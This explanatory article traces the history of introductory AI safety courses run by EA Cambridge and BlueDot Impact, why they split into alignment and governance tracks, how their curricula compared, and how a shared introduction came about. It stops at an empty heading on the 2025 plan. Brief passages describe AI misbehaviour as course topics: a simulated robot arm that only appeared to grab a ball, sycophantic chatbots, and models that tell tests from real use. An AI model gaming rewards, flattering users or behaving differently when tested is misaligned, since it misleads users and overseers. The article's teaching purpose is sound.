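# Separate alignment and governance tracks in introductory AI safety courses

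## What are introductory AI safety courses, and where did they come from?

Introductory AI safety courses are short programmes for people who want to understand the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and perhaps help reduce them. Nonprofit organisations and student societies run them, often free of charge. A typical course lasts about eight weeks and consists of reading and small-group discussion, with few lectures. The best-known series grew out of a reading list that a doctoral student compiled in Cambridge, England. Ten people tried out the list in early 2021. It mostly covered one technical problem, called alignment. Many courses now also cover law and policy, and their organisers have made different choices about whether to teach both to the same students.

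Alignment is the technical problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, though other people's goals may count too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a system's propensity to act in line with human intentions, values or norms, and adds that these may be the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Technical AI safety is a wider term for research on the AI systems themselves. It includes alignment, robustness (whether a system stays safe in unusual conditions or under attack), evaluation (testing what a system can and will do) and interpretability (understanding its inner workings). AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how people develop and use AI.

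Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can stop taking his blood-pressure tablets because he feels fine, and the chatbot agrees. An alignment researcher would want to know why training produced a system that flatters users even when this could hurt them (known as sycophancy), and how to train it differently. A researcher in another part of technical AI safety might study whether a cleverly worded question gets past the safeguards the company added after the first complaints. A governance researcher would ask whether the law should require the company to test for such answers before release, and who should check the tests. As of February 2026, the law mostly did not require such testing. Bengio and colleagues found that twelve companies had published or updated plans for managing the risks of stronger models during 2025, but that most such measures were voluntary.

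Alignment and governance overlap most in testing. A rule against releasing any model that fails a safety test is only as good as the test, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. People who draft such rules therefore need some technical knowledge, and people who design the tests have reason to care how regulators will use the results. A large part of designing a course is deciding how much each group needs to know about the other's subject.

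### How a cohort course works

Many of the courses follow a pattern set by the Cambridge series, AGI Safety Fundamentals, which its organisers later renamed AI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that matches or surpasses people at almost all mental tasks.) Under the archived 2022 alignment curriculum, which Richard Ngo compiled and maintained, participants join a cohort of four to six people with similar prior knowledge of machine learning and safety. Each week they spend about two hours on the core readings and one exercise, then meet for an hour and a half for a discussion led by a facilitator. An optional opening week for people new to machine learning has a lecture and group exercises instead of the discussion.

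The second week, on how AI systems might come to have the wrong goals, is a fair sample. It has four core readings, which Ngo expected to take 90 minutes altogether:

- examples of systems that exploited loopholes in badly specified objectives
- a paper on systems that learn a wrong goal even when the objective is right
- a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, arguing that almost any goal would give a powerful AI reasons to misbehave, for instance by seeking power
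- an essay by Ngo on how these problems might arise in current machine learning

One exercise is to devise a toy experiment that could demonstrate the wrong-goal problem. During the session, the facilitator can fall back on prompts that need no preparation. One prompt is whether, for an AI that tries to do what a person wants, "what a person wants" means what the person says, what they think, or what they would think after much longer reflection. Ngo told participants to expect some confusion from the readings, because the discussion was meant to clear it up.

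The project phase, called a capstone in early rounds, follows the seventh week. Participants have about four weeks to work on a project of their choice, which they present at a final session. The aim is for them to contribute something, however small, after weeks of discussing other people's work.

This adds up to about 25 hours of reading and discussion before the project, which is enough to introduce people to the field but not to train them in it. Ngo said the curriculum did not aim to teach programming or practical machine learning, and that people who mainly wanted those skills should take other courses. Course length has not changed much since. BlueDot Impact, the nonprofit that now runs the series, says each of its current courses takes 25 to 40 hours, which participants can spread over several weeks or complete in one intensive week.

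The readings are free online, but participants meet in groups mainly because the organisers think people keep going when others expect them to turn up. The organisers put their completion rate at 75 to 80%, compared with roughly 20% for large open online courses. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of groups, because the organisers chose participants from a pool of applicants, while anyone can sign up for an open course. But the gap is large enough that the groups plausibly account for some of it.

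Student groups at Harvard and MIT adapted the course to remove homework. *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups* describes their version, which has eight two-hour meetings where participants do all the reading in the room, and recommends it to other groups that meet in person.

### Learning the subject before 2021

In 2020, newcomers who asked how to learn about AI safety usually heard two pieces of advice. One was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work. The posts weren't ordered for teaching, and beginners had no good way to tell important posts from half-baked ones or to know what a post assumed. Some people spent months or years reading on their own, trying to work out who was doing what and why it mattered.

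The other advice was to talk to researchers. This took up a lot of the researchers' time, as they explained the same basic ideas and recommended the same few posts in call after call. It also favoured confident people, because many others did not like asking an expert basic questions and so never called.

There were also open reading groups, including one in Cambridge that was then the city's only regular AI safety activity. Members read a paper or a blog post and met to discuss it, but nobody had made clear whether people needed to know machine learning first. Attendance stayed low, although plenty of people were interested in joining. One of the organisers later drew the lesson that "a space for everyone is a space for no-one". Newcomers could not follow the conversation and did not come back, and experienced members got little out of it because they kept explaining the same introductory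 concepts to whoever was new that week.

RAISE, an earlier project to produce an online course, closed without succeeding. In a note added to *RAISE post-mortem* in November 2021, its founder compared it with the new Cambridge course and concluded, with some surprise, that money and senior staff were not the main difference. The Cambridge organisers had used existing materials, while RAISE had tried to write its own. That probably explains much of the difference in outcome, but perhaps not all of it. One sceptic of RAISE complained that the people behind it seemed to have no experience of alignment research and lacked the technical background they were trying to teach. The Cambridge course had Ngo, who was working on the foundations of the alignment problem.

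### From reading group to curriculum

The Cambridge course began with a conversation in November 2020 about the state of the local reading group, according to Hear This Idea's *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022). The conversation was between Ngo, then a doctoral student at the university, and Dewi Erwan, a former executive director of the student and community group EA Cambridge. Ngo offered to put together a curriculum that would introduce people to the subject in a sensible order, and Erwan took on running the programme. At first, they only wanted to prepare newcomers for the reading group.

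The first round ran from January to March 2021. Erwan and Ngo invited leaders of local AI safety groups around the world, and ten signed up. Ngo led one cohort of five for seven weeks, and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whose papers are on the reading list, led the other. The round was meant to test the curriculum and prepare the ten to facilitate later rounds. The participants already led AI safety groups, so they were clearly unlike the newcomers the course was meant to help, which limited the round's value as a test. It made more sense as a way to find facilitators, since a course built on groups of five needs many. Ngo revised the curriculum substantially afterwards, and the organisers opened the next round, in summer 2021, to applicants from anywhere.

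Some people in the field doubted that a course was a good idea. Many of them had entered it by working through the source material alone, and they suspected that anyone serious could do the same. The organisers agreed that a person willing to do that may well make a good researcher. But even such a person wastes time assembling a reading list and may never find the best pieces. A published curriculum also gives outsiders something specific to criticise.

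The other worry was that a course about AGI would draw attention to AGI and inspire more people to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. The organisers replied that most applicants said they wanted to work on safety, and that the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made any extra attention from a small course negligible. The second point is true, but it could not have influenced their decision in 2021. They went ahead because they judged that opening up the field was worth the risk.

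### The organisers

EA Cambridge, which ran the early rounds, is part of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The team behind those rounds founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022 to concentrate on courses (BlueDot Impact, *Who we are*). By its own count, the organisation has now trained more than 10,000 people across its AI and biosecurity courses, and it moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026 (BlueDot Impact, *About us*). The same page dates its expansion into AI governance to 2023, but the team had already run governance cohorts from Cambridge in 2021.

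Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building nonprofit in San Francisco, in 2022. The public knows it best for a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which hundreds of researchers and public figures signed. Its teaching includes a technical course on machine learning safety and a non-technical textbook and course called *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, according to the center's *CAIS Field Building*.

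Student groups at universities such as Harvard, MIT and Toronto run their own versions, some adapted from the Cambridge curriculum. They get help from organisations such as Kairos, a nonprofit that gives new groups start-up funding and connects their leaders with more experienced organisers.

### Three designs

These organisers have arranged technical and governance material in three main ways.

Some introductory AI safety courses offer separate tracks, each with its own curriculum and intended audience. University of Toronto Economics' *Studying AI safety through student collaboration* describes a student society preparing introductory fellowships with one track on governance and another on alignment. Each group can study its subject in more depth, but applicants have to choose a track before studying either subject, and organisers need a reading list and knowledgeable facilitators for each.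 The separation is rarely complete. Ngo's 2022 alignment curriculum, for example, gave part of its last week of readings to governance.

A combined course teaches alignment and governance to the same students throughout, so they don't have to choose between the two. The eight-week reading group in MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), which shares its name with the Cambridge series, covers the direction of AI progress, the evidence for misalignment, technical approaches to safety and the policy landscape. Because the students do no work between meetings, time spent on policy leaves less for the technical material.

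BlueDot Impact now encourages people to take a shared introductory course, AGI Strategy, before they choose a technical or governance one, and says that most people do. AGI Strategy covers where AI is heading and what it would take for that to go well. Participants can then take Technical AI Safety, for people with a technical background who want to align or control AI models, or Frontier AI Governance, which covers the role of governments. They choose later and should be better informed when they do, but each course takes 25 to 40 hours, so the two together take 50 to 80.

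## Why did the first large course split into two tracks?

In late May 2021, EA Cambridge opened applications for the second round of AGI Safety Fundamentals. Erwan expected about 50 people to apply. More than 250 did, perhaps partly because lockdowns had made people keener on online courses, and the organisers accepted 168 of them. Some people also asked for a governance track, so the organisers put together a short reading list. By the following January, a full governance curriculum had replaced it.

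### Three weeks of governance in summer 2021

The round ran through July and August with 28 facilitators. Cohorts of about five people met once a week for seven weeks, and participants could then spend about ten hours on a project. Most cohorts followed Ngo's alignment curriculum to the end. The governance cohorts followed it for four weeks and then switched to the governance readings for the last three. At about three and a half hours a week, they spent roughly 14 hours on alignment and 10 on governance.

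Ngo had put the arguments for worrying about AGI in the first half of the curriculum and the proposed technical solutions in the second. In the version he published that October, the last three weeks covered ways of breaking hard tasks into parts that people can check, other approaches such as interpretability, and governance. If the summer version was similar, the governance cohorts learned why alignment might be difficult but missed most of the ideas for solving it.

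Only three of the 28 facilitators specialised in policy or governance. Five facilitators led two cohorts each and the other 23 led one each, for a total of 33. The three specialists could therefore have led at most six cohorts, with about 30 participants in total. Any further governance cohorts would have needed a facilitator whose expertise was technical.

The organisers had also built their admissions process around technical knowledge. They ranked participants by their estimated knowledge of AI safety, machine learning expertise and career level, and grouped people of similar rank. They sorted facilitators into categories that ran from "compsci undergrad" to "ML pro". This suited discussions of alignment research, but it did little to distinguish an experienced policy adviser from someone senior in an unrelated job, which would have mattered in a governance cohort.

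Two participants made comments relevant to governance. One felt that some of the content, "Governance of AI agenda" in particular, repeated intuitions and open questions without conveying knowledge. This probably refers to a research agenda by Allan Dafoe, a governance researcher then at Oxford, which was a common first reading in the field. The complaint describes the reading fairly, since a research agenda is mostly a list of questions. It may also have been true of the field, which Ngo himself described as still young, and a beginner's course can only choose better readings from what people have written.

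The other participant came away less confident that "single-single alignment", getting one AI system to do what one person wants, would be enough, and more worried about incentives and societal problems. Even if every company managed this kind of alignment, they might still race to release barely tested systems, because each would lose customers by waiting. This is a good reason to teach governance, and at least as good a reason to teach it to alignment researchers, who would get little of it in a separate track.

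The organisers chose the two comments from 83 feedback forms to illustrate a range of views, and did not say which kind of cohort either person had been in. Two comments are too few to establish how most participants felt about the governance readings.

### A governance curriculum

When Ngo published the curriculum for the next round in October 2021, the organisers still planned to replace only weeks five to seven for people who preferred governance. They said they hoped to offer this governance track, which they thought would be accessible to people from a wider range of academic backgrounds. By the end of November, the track had become much larger than those three weeks.

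*AI Governance Course* (2021) announced the AI Governance Fundamentals programme. Participants would spend eight weeks on readings, group discussions and talks, then four weeks on a project, at two to four hours a week throughout. Organisers from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a programme on threats to humanity's survival, designed the curriculum with Ngo.

The main reason its author gave for the split was that governance had "no scalable introduction". The author meant an introduction that offered breadth, depth, context, accountability and information about careers, and cited anecdotal evidence that people had trouble finding even a few of these in one place.

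This seems to have been roughly true. Governance reading lists did exist, including one from a reading group in Oxford in spring 2020. But someone looking for a syllabus in 2021 might have found one compiled from four older lists. It had sections on forecasting, China and American public opinion, among other things, and ended unfinished, with a note that the "remainder is in flux". A newcomer using a list like this would have had to read it alone.

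Newcomers to alignment had been in much the same position a year earlier, and the organisers were now applying the same remedy to governance. This is a good argument for creating a governance course, but it doesn't settle who should take the course. An organiser could accept the argument and still want alignment students to do the governance readings too.

When a reader asked whether the programme would run again the next year, *AI Governance Course* replied that it probably would, but that the organisers did not want to commit before seeing how the first round went. The reply suggested that the reader start on the curriculum straight away, because a six-month delay could matter to someone considering a change of career.

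### From two tracks to two courses

The round that ran from January to March 2022 offered both tracks. The organisers intended the alignment track for people with a background in mathematics or computer science who were considering technical safety research, and the governance track for people considering a career in policy or governance. They specified no academic background for the governance track, so a computer scientist who wanted to work for a government belonged there.

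The tracks ran at the same time under the same organisers, and both ended with a project. Facilitators in either track could receive £800. The tracks differed in their readings, participants and facilitators.

The split probably changed who could facilitate. Applicants needed to know roughly half of the material in either curriculum, so a policy researcher could lead a governance cohort without being able to explain reinforcement learning. Before the round, the organisers warned that they would probably run short of facilitators with relevant expertise. BlueDot Impact later described facilitator recruitment for the 2022 alignment course as "a significant barrier to growth", with the team sending last-minute messages to anyone in its network who might be willing. Two tracks let the organisers recruit from two pools of experts, though a spare facilitator in one track could not necessarily fill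 a gap in the other.

Governance lost space in the alignment track. It had its own week in the October 2021 curriculum, but by late 2022 Ngo had put it in the same week as careers advice and agent foundations, a mathematical approach to describing AI systems that are part of the world they act in.

By 2023 the organisers, now working as BlueDot Impact, were recruiting for the two subjects separately. The alignment course ran from February to April. The team said it was most excited about applicants who were well placed to go into technical alignment research, such as professional software engineers and students of technical subjects. It still expected a quarter to a half of participants to come from other backgrounds, including people who ran AI safety groups and wanted to understand alignment better. In the same announcement, the team promised a governance course in early 2023, for which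 it expected a different mix of people.

The governance course ran from July to September, somewhat later than planned. It was apparently the team's first under its new name, which would explain why BlueDot Impact dates its expansion into governance to 2023. The organisers thought they could particularly help three groups: people with policy experience, people with technical skills who wanted to use them in governance, and students or others early in their careers. They expected at least a quarter of participants to belong to none of these groups.

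The organisers also changed how they formed cohorts. The alignment course grouped people by their machine learning experience and knowledge of AI safety, while the governance course grouped them by policy expertise. An experienced civil servant who had never trained a model could now be in a cohort with other experienced civil servants. This is the clearest practical benefit of the split, although the organisers could presumably have asked about policy experience in a single course.

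### What the organisers said at the time

In 2021 and 2022, the organisers gave three reasons for the split: some people wanted a governance track, governance led to different careers from alignment, and nobody else offered a good introduction to governance at scale.

The evidence of demand is the weakest. The organisers reported "some demand" in 2021 and gave no number. Later accounts describe strong demand, but for the courses in general. In *Jamie Bernardi*, an article for his old college's magazine, Bernardi (2023) recalled that he had planned to run the courses alongside his own research, but demand grew sharply and they took over. He said the team founded BlueDot Impact because of that demand. *AGI Safety Fundamentals programme is contracting a low-code engineer* (Jamie B, 2022) gives participant figures for the first three rounds but does not separate the tracks either, and its figure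 for summer 2021 is 230, well above the 168 that the organisers reported elsewhere. Governance may have been a large part of the growth, or it may have been a small part and the organisers added a track because it took little extra work.

The point about careers has better support, because the organisers wrote it into their descriptions of who each track was for. Erwan had also concluded from the summer round that he should be clearer with participants that technical research would not suit all of them, especially while there were so few jobs. But the alternatives he suggested were building up machine learning skills or working on a different global problem, not governance. Elsewhere, he listed training people in machine learning "(and governance?)" among the things the field still needed. The question mark suggests that he was less sure what governance people would need after an introductory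 course.

The course probably split because some people asked for governance, the organisers had a format they could reuse, and a group at Stanford was willing to do most of the work on a new curriculum. The organisers were probably not acting on a theory of how people learn about AI safety. None of this implies that teaching the two subjects together had gone badly. The organisers published no comparison between the governance and alignment cohorts of 2021, and three weeks of readings would have been a weak basis for one.

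### A space for everyone

Jamie Bernardi, who had run the Cambridge reading group and took on the courses in 2021, later came closest to offering a theory of the split. His lesson from the group was that "a space for everyone is a space for no-one." Its members had all come to discuss technical AI safety but differed in how much they already knew about it, so the lesson supports grouping people by prior knowledge more directly than by subject.

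Most of his practical advice is also about participants' level of knowledge. He suggested that organisers label beginner events as introductory and state what they assume people know, such as how to program a simple neural network. By this standard, EA Cambridge had largely dealt with the problem before there was a governance track, because it already put people of similar knowledge in the same cohort. The cohorts could all follow one curriculum without the mismatch that had emptied the reading group.

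The lesson does apply to subjects when people know one much better than another. Suppose a cohort contains a policy adviser and a doctoral student in machine learning. In a week on training systems from human feedback, the adviser needs the facilitator to explain what a reward is. In a week on regulation, the student needs to hear how a technical standard gains legal force. Each holds up the discussion in a different week, and matching them by overall level would not help, because overall they are about equal.

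A short course can't remove this difference by teaching each group the other's field. Bernardi pointed out that learning machine learning takes weeks or months of full-time work, while the course took about five hours a week for eight weeks. Parts of governance, he added, similarly require a background in international relations. He therefore recommended that organisers consider carefully which skills their intended audience already has and, where they could, offer something else to people outside that audience. The governance track fits that advice well.

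His lesson gives organisers no reason to separate people who know little about either subject. A first-year student leaning towards policy and one leaning towards research are both beginners, and either may change their mind by the spring.

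## How much did the alignment and governance courses differ?

Many students took both of BlueDot Impact's courses, so they cared how much the second would repeat the first. By 2024 the two had the same format, similar opening weeks and the same kind of final project. But most weekly discussions covered different subjects, and the 2023 versions had even less in common.

The table compares the weekly topics. The 2023 columns follow BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* and *AI Governance (2023)*, and the last column follows its *AI Governance (2024-2025)*. The later alignment column shows the version that BlueDot Impact taught from June 2024. BlueDot Impact's *Governance Course* gives April 2025 as the date of its last update, so the governance topics taught in 2024 may have been somewhat different.

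| Week | Alignment, early 2023 | Governance, mid-2023 | Alignment, from June 2024 | Governance, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Artificial general intelligence | Introduction to machine learning | AI and the years ahead | How AI systems work |
| 2 | Reward misspecification and instrumental convergence | Potential catastrophic risks | What is AI alignment? | The promise and perils of AI |
| 3 | Goal misgeneralisation | Challenges in achieving AI safety | Learning from human (or AI) feedback | Foundations of AI governance |
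| 4 | Task decomposition | Standards and regulations | Scalable oversight | The AI policy toolkit |
| 5 | Adversarial techniques | Non-proliferation | Robustness, unlearning and control | How AI is governed today |
| 6 | Interpretability | International agreements | Mechanistic interpretability | Governance at frontier AI companies |
| 7 | Governance, or agent foundations | Additional proposals | Technical governance approaches | Proposals to govern AI |
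| 8 | Careers and projects | Career advice | Contributing to AI safety | Contributing to AI governance |

### Alignment in early 2023

After an optional introduction to machine learning, the alignment course spent a week on what AGI might be and when it might arrive, then two weeks on how training can go wrong.

Reward misspecification means rewarding a system for something slightly different from what its designers want. Reynolds, in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, describes a simulated robot arm whose task was to grab a ball. It learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so anyone judging by the camera's view would have rewarded it for only appearing to hold the ball.

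Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is right, because a different goal may produce the same behaviour during training. Reynolds, who facilitated a cohort that year, compares this to evolution, which favoured people who had more children but produced people who also want to be happy and sometimes choose to have none.

The next three weeks covered possible remedies. Task decomposition means splitting a job into parts that people can check. In one reading, researchers trained a model to summarise short sections of a novel and then summarise the summaries, so that people could assess its work without reading the whole book. Adversarial techniques have AI systems find faults in each other's work, for example by debating or writing critiques. The interpretability week had the most reading, at two hours, according to BlueDot Impact. Reynolds's list marks several of the course's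 readings as "Advanced ML".

The final week of discussion was on governance unless the cohort preferred agent foundations, a more mathematical topic. Reynolds preferred governance, but his cohort chose agent foundations, so its members could finish the course without a session on governance. One cohort's choice doesn't show how often this happened.

Cohorts that kept the default had about an hour and a half of governance reading. BlueDot Impact told them in *Unit 7* that a technical solution to alignment was "just part of the puzzle", and admitted that they could not go into much depth in one week. The readings covered races between developers, government monitoring of AI, the tools available to the US government, and information security, mostly protecting valuable models from theft. One reading described a plan to check compliance with agreements on large training runs by monitoring the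 computing power they use.

The organisers left out the harms that existing AI systems caused. They also said little about specific policies, partly because people had done relatively little work on putting policies into practice. They referred anyone who wanted to evaluate individual policies to the governance course. Students who did the week's reading would have learned why governance might matter, but not enough to comment on a draft law.

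### Governance in mid-2023

The governance course began with three weeks on other topics before turning to governance. Students first learned how machine learning works, then what catastrophes AI might cause or worsen, and then why it is difficult to make AI safe. Reynolds, in *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, gives about 100 minutes of reading for the first of these weeks and 80 minutes for each of the other two.

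The next three weeks followed a single argument. A government can set standards for its own AI companies, such as requiring them to test new models for dangerous abilities. Companies in other countries might ignore those standards, so the following week was about non-proliferation, or keeping the most advanced AI away from countries that do not regulate it. In its outline, BlueDot Impact suggests that a coalition of cautious countries could stay ahead by restricting exports of AI chips, guarding against theft and using immigration policy to attract skilled people.

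The coalition could also try to bring in more countries, which was the subject of the week on international agreements. Each country would want evidence that the others were keeping their promises, but none would want inspectors to learn its secrets. Students therefore read about cryptography and ways to verify limits on training by monitoring chips. They also read about past agreements on other technologies.

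The seventh week briefly covered other ideas, including slowing AI down and a "CERN for AI", a joint international laboratory modelled on the particle physics centre near Geneva. The last week gave career advice, with separate readings on policy work in the United States and Europe and on work related to China. Another reading argued that AI governance needs technical work, which gave engineers on the course a reason to stay in the field.

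### What each course taught of the other subject

By Reynolds's timings, the first three weeks of the governance course took up 260 of its 695 minutes of reading, or 37%. That is almost three times the reading time of the alignment course's governance week, so at first sight governance students learned far more about the other subject than alignment students did.

But much of that opening was background that both groups needed. Only the third week and two of the second week's five readings were mainly about alignment. If the five readings were of similar length, the alignment material comes to a little under two hours, not much more than alignment students spent on governance.

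Most of what governance students learned about alignment was why it is hard. They read about AI systems that exploit loopholes in their objectives, deception, and the difficulty of measuring whether a system is safe. They had no week on task decomposition, adversarial techniques or interpretability, the three main groups of remedies in the alignment course. The governance cohorts of summer 2021 had probably missed the same material. A policy adviser could finish the governance course convinced that companies should have to prove their models safe, but knowing little about how researchers could do that.

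The two courses also shared few readings. Of the 40 main readings that Reynolds lists for governance, only six were also main readings for alignment, and three of those were in the alignment course's optional week on machine learning. The other three were an overview of recent progress in AI, an article on loopholes in objectives and an essay by Holden Karnofsky on the risks of deploying powerful AI in a race. A student who moved from one course to the other in 2023 would have recognised some of the ideas in the first three weeks, but few of the readings.

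### The 2024 revisions

After the early 2023 round of its alignment course, BlueDot Impact did not run another for a year. The course returned in March 2024 with a broader opening, which made it more like the governance course.

The first discussion in the alignment course included a governance exercise, which would have suited the other course at least as well. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024) gives 45 of its 110 minutes to a role-play about a fictional company, Agentia AI, that will release an extremely capable system in 24 hours. Only the company and the cohort know, and the cohort has to agree on what to do. Halfway through, they learn that North Korea has stolen the model and is threatening to use it unless the United States helps it expand its nuclear weapons programme. World leaders then ask the cohort for ideas.

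The alignment course now also covered the main ways training can go wrong in one session instead of two. Each participant had to research a case of AI misbehaviour, teach it to a partner, and say whether the designers had set the wrong objective (outer misalignment) or the system had learned a different one (inner misalignment). The next session covered training models with people's judgements of their answers, the method behind most chatbots. Later sessions covered scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check) and interpretability.

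Governance was no longer optional, as every cohort had a session called "Technical governance approaches", and agent foundations disappeared from the list of units. In March this session also covered AI control (limiting the damage that a model could do even if it were misaligned). BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates* (2024) describes AI control as a little out of place there. For the June round the organisers moved it to a new session with robustness and unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model), partly to leave more room for governance.

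The readings that remained in BlueDot Impact's Unit 7 took 80 minutes and were closely related to the students' own field. They included pieces on testing models, the weaknesses of watermarks for AI-generated content, and computing power as a means of regulation. All alignment students now studied some governance, but mainly the parts where a technical researcher could contribute, and they had no session on how laws work.

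The governance course, by contrast, came to cover less alignment. In 2023 it spent a full week on the difficulty of making AI safe. The spring 2024 material in BlueDot Impact's podcast of governance readings still included an introduction to alignment and a textbook chapter on rogue AIs. In the final version, one of the seven core readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* was about alignment, with more in the optional readings. The unit also covered the benefits of AI and its other risks. BlueDot Impact may have thought this was enough because it also offered an alignment course. Its early 2024 page for the *AI Governance Course* already told people with a technical background who wanted to study alignment research that the alignment course was "likely a much better match".

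This made room for more about how governments and companies behave. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* covered existing regulation, and its core readings included a news story about the California governor's veto of an AI safety bill. *Unit 4* covered the tools of policymaking and ways to make society more resilient to harm from AI. Non-proliferation and international agreements no longer had separate weeks, though the governance course's *Unit 7* still had readings on computing power and international institutions. The alignment course also included the reading on computing power.

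The courses had more in common at the start. Of the six core readings in Unit 1 of BlueDot Impact's alignment course, two were also core readings in Unit 1 of its governance course, a third was in the governance course's second unit, and two more were optional readings for governance students.

### Nine weeks out of thirteen

BlueDot Impact described both courses as having three parts:

- four weeks for an icebreaker and an introduction to AI
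- four weeks of core content
- five weeks of projects

Only the core content was clearly different. The other nine of the 13 weeks, or about 69%, had the same function in both courses. BlueDot Impact gave a slightly lower estimate, saying that "almost two-thirds" of the course was shared. It did not explain the calculation and may have been speaking loosely. It added that the exact amount was debatable because projects could be similar or different.

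That caveat matters more than the gap between the two figures. In the 2024 rounds, participants in both courses chose an idea, worked on it for four weeks with feedback from a cohort, and shared the result. But on that same schedule, a software engineer might test a method for detecting deception during the alignment course and write a memo on export controls during the governance one. The engineer would already know the weekly advice on planning and writing by the second course, but would still learn different things from the new project. Some participants asked to do more than one project, which suggests they didn't see a second one as repetition.

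The two courses' project weeks differed in 2023. BlueDot Impact later said that year's alignment projects were more about things like career planning than about doing research. The governance course let people choose among project tracks, and at least one of these, the field-building track, had its own reading list, which included material on how public health became an established field.

The last week before the projects, on how to contribute to the field, is also hard to classify. It had the same purpose in both courses, but a future civil servant and a future machine learning researcher need different career advice. The 13 weeks seem to consist of the icebreaker, eight taught sessions and four weeks of project work. If so, BlueDot Impact's five project weeks include this eighth session.

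A better measure of repetition is how much teaching a shared introduction could have replaced. When BlueDot Impact later proposed a shared introductory course, it expected to remove the first two or three of the eight taught sessions from each existing course, or between a quarter and three-eighths of the sessions. At about five hours a week, a student who took both courses would have repeated roughly 10 to 15 hours. Some students did complain about the repetition, but it was much less than two-thirds of a course.

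The people who built the alignment and governance courses saw them as nearly the same course with different middle sections. BlueDot Impact's proposal describes starting to design a third course, on AI regulation, and realising that this meant redesigning the same introduction again. By early 2025 the organisers were also offering a short version of the governance course, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Fast-Track*, that left out the introduction to AI and assumed a basic knowledge of policy, so the middle section could evidently be taught on its own.

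The two courses began with common material and then diverged. Someone who had completed the alignment course would still have found five or six of the eight governance sessions largely new. Students who took only one course would have had a single session on the other subject, or a single core reading in the last version of the governance course.

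## Why did BlueDot later put a shared course before the specialised ones?

In September 2024 Adam Jones, then BlueDot Impact's technical AI specialist, proposed moving the opening material shared by the alignment and governance courses into a separate course. BlueDot tried a version of this in December. In 2025 it planned four parallel courses instead, but one of them, AGI Strategy, has since become the introduction to the others.

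Jones's reasons were mostly practical. He did not argue that alignment students needed to know more about governance, or the other way round.

### Complaints about the long courses

Some participants had told BlueDot that the repeated sessions weren't engaging, and others hesitated to apply for a second course because of them. Staff also complained about maintaining two similar introductions, since keeping each session up to date meant reading feedback, checking which resources worked and finding replacements.

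Most of the other problems on Jones's list came from the length of the courses and the way people got into them:

- A new round started only every three or four months, so applicants could lose interest while they waited. The longest wait had already fallen from about a year to about three months.
- Only about half of the people who reached the application form from a LinkedIn advertisement went on to apply.
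- Over 13 weeks, an emergency was more likely to interrupt someone's studies. Anyone who came back later had even more material to repeat.
- Staff had to turn away borderline applicants whom they could have judged better after seeing them in a session or two.

The evidence for these points was uneven. Jones did not say how many participants had complained about repetition. He had heard from other groups running the courses that one long course attracted fewer people than two short ones, but he gave no figures and noted that BlueDot could easily test this. He also accepted that some of the people who abandoned the form would not have taken the course anyway.

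### What Jones proposed

The new introduction would have five self-paced online sessions. Anyone could start at any time without applying, and would pass each session by completing exercises marked by a computer or other students. Jones took the first two sessions, on how AI systems work and why people build them, from the alignment course, and the next two, on risks and benefits, from the governance course. A new final session would describe the main areas of AI safety and help students choose what to do next.

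BlueDot could then shorten the alignment and governance courses to about four weeks each, and more easily add new courses of the same length.

Jones also wanted to remove the governance session from the alignment course, because students could now more easily take the governance course afterwards. Students who did so would learn far more about governance than before, but those who stopped after alignment would get only the governance material in the introduction, which might be less than the removed session had covered.

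The proposal would also make projects a separate course. Jones knew a couple of people already working on AI safety who would have benefited from the readings but hadn't applied because they didn't want to do a project. A separate course would also let BlueDot try other formats, such as a hackathon or a week of intensive writing. The main risk was that fewer people would do a project. When BlueDot made projects closer to compulsory on the alignment course, it received more and better projects, though it changed many other things at the same time. Jones thought this part of the proposal was probably less valuable than the shared introduction, and that BlueDot could do either without the other.

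He acknowledged that an open introductory course had risks. It might bring in ten times as many students, which could overwhelm the staff or the software. Its certificates might make BlueDot's other certificates worth less, and students could cheat on the exercises fairly easily. People who already knew the material might find it dull.

The hardest choice was whether to have facilitators. Jones thought students would probably benefit from discussing the ideas, but discussions would require an application process to limit numbers, which would bring back one of the barriers he was trying to remove. He leaned towards having no facilitators so that the course could reach more people.

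### What BlueDot launched

BlueDot chose to use facilitators for its shared course. BlueDot Impact's *Launching a 5-day Intro to Transformative AI course* (2024) invited applications for a course from 2 to 6 December 2024, with three hours of work a day and expert-led discussions in small cohorts. "Transformative AI" means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The course had 20 places, according to BlueDot Impact's *Intro to Transformative AI*. The first three units covered how AI systems work, what people are building and why, and the promise of AI, so the content stayed close to Jones's outline, though the format differed.

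A specialised course followed within days. In *Fast-track your path to technical AI safety research*, Dewi Erwan (2024) offered another 20 places on a five-day alignment course, from 9 to 13 December, for people who already had machine learning skills, and said that BlueDot was experimenting. A governance equivalent came soon after. Both "fast-tracks" took about 15 hours. AI Safety Fundamentals listed the introductory course "or equivalent" among the entry requirements in *AI Alignment Fast-Track*, and set the same condition for governance.

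For a few weeks, BlueDot had roughly the structure that Jones had proposed. A student could take the introduction and both specialised courses in about 45 hours, compared with roughly 80 hours for the taught weeks of the two long courses. But the fast-tracks were shortened versions of the long courses, so much of the saving came from covering less. BlueDot ran the last round of each fast-track in the week of 24 February 2025.

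Other parts of the proposal appeared as separate products. BlueDot Impact offered a five-day Writing Intensive, in which people turned what they had learned on a course into a published article. Its *Economics of Transformative AI Fast-Track* was a five-day course for economists, the kind of course Jones had expected to become easier to add. The nearest thing to his open introduction was *The Future of AI Course*, which is free, self-paced and requires no technical background. It takes two hours, much less than he had suggested.

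### The 2025 plan

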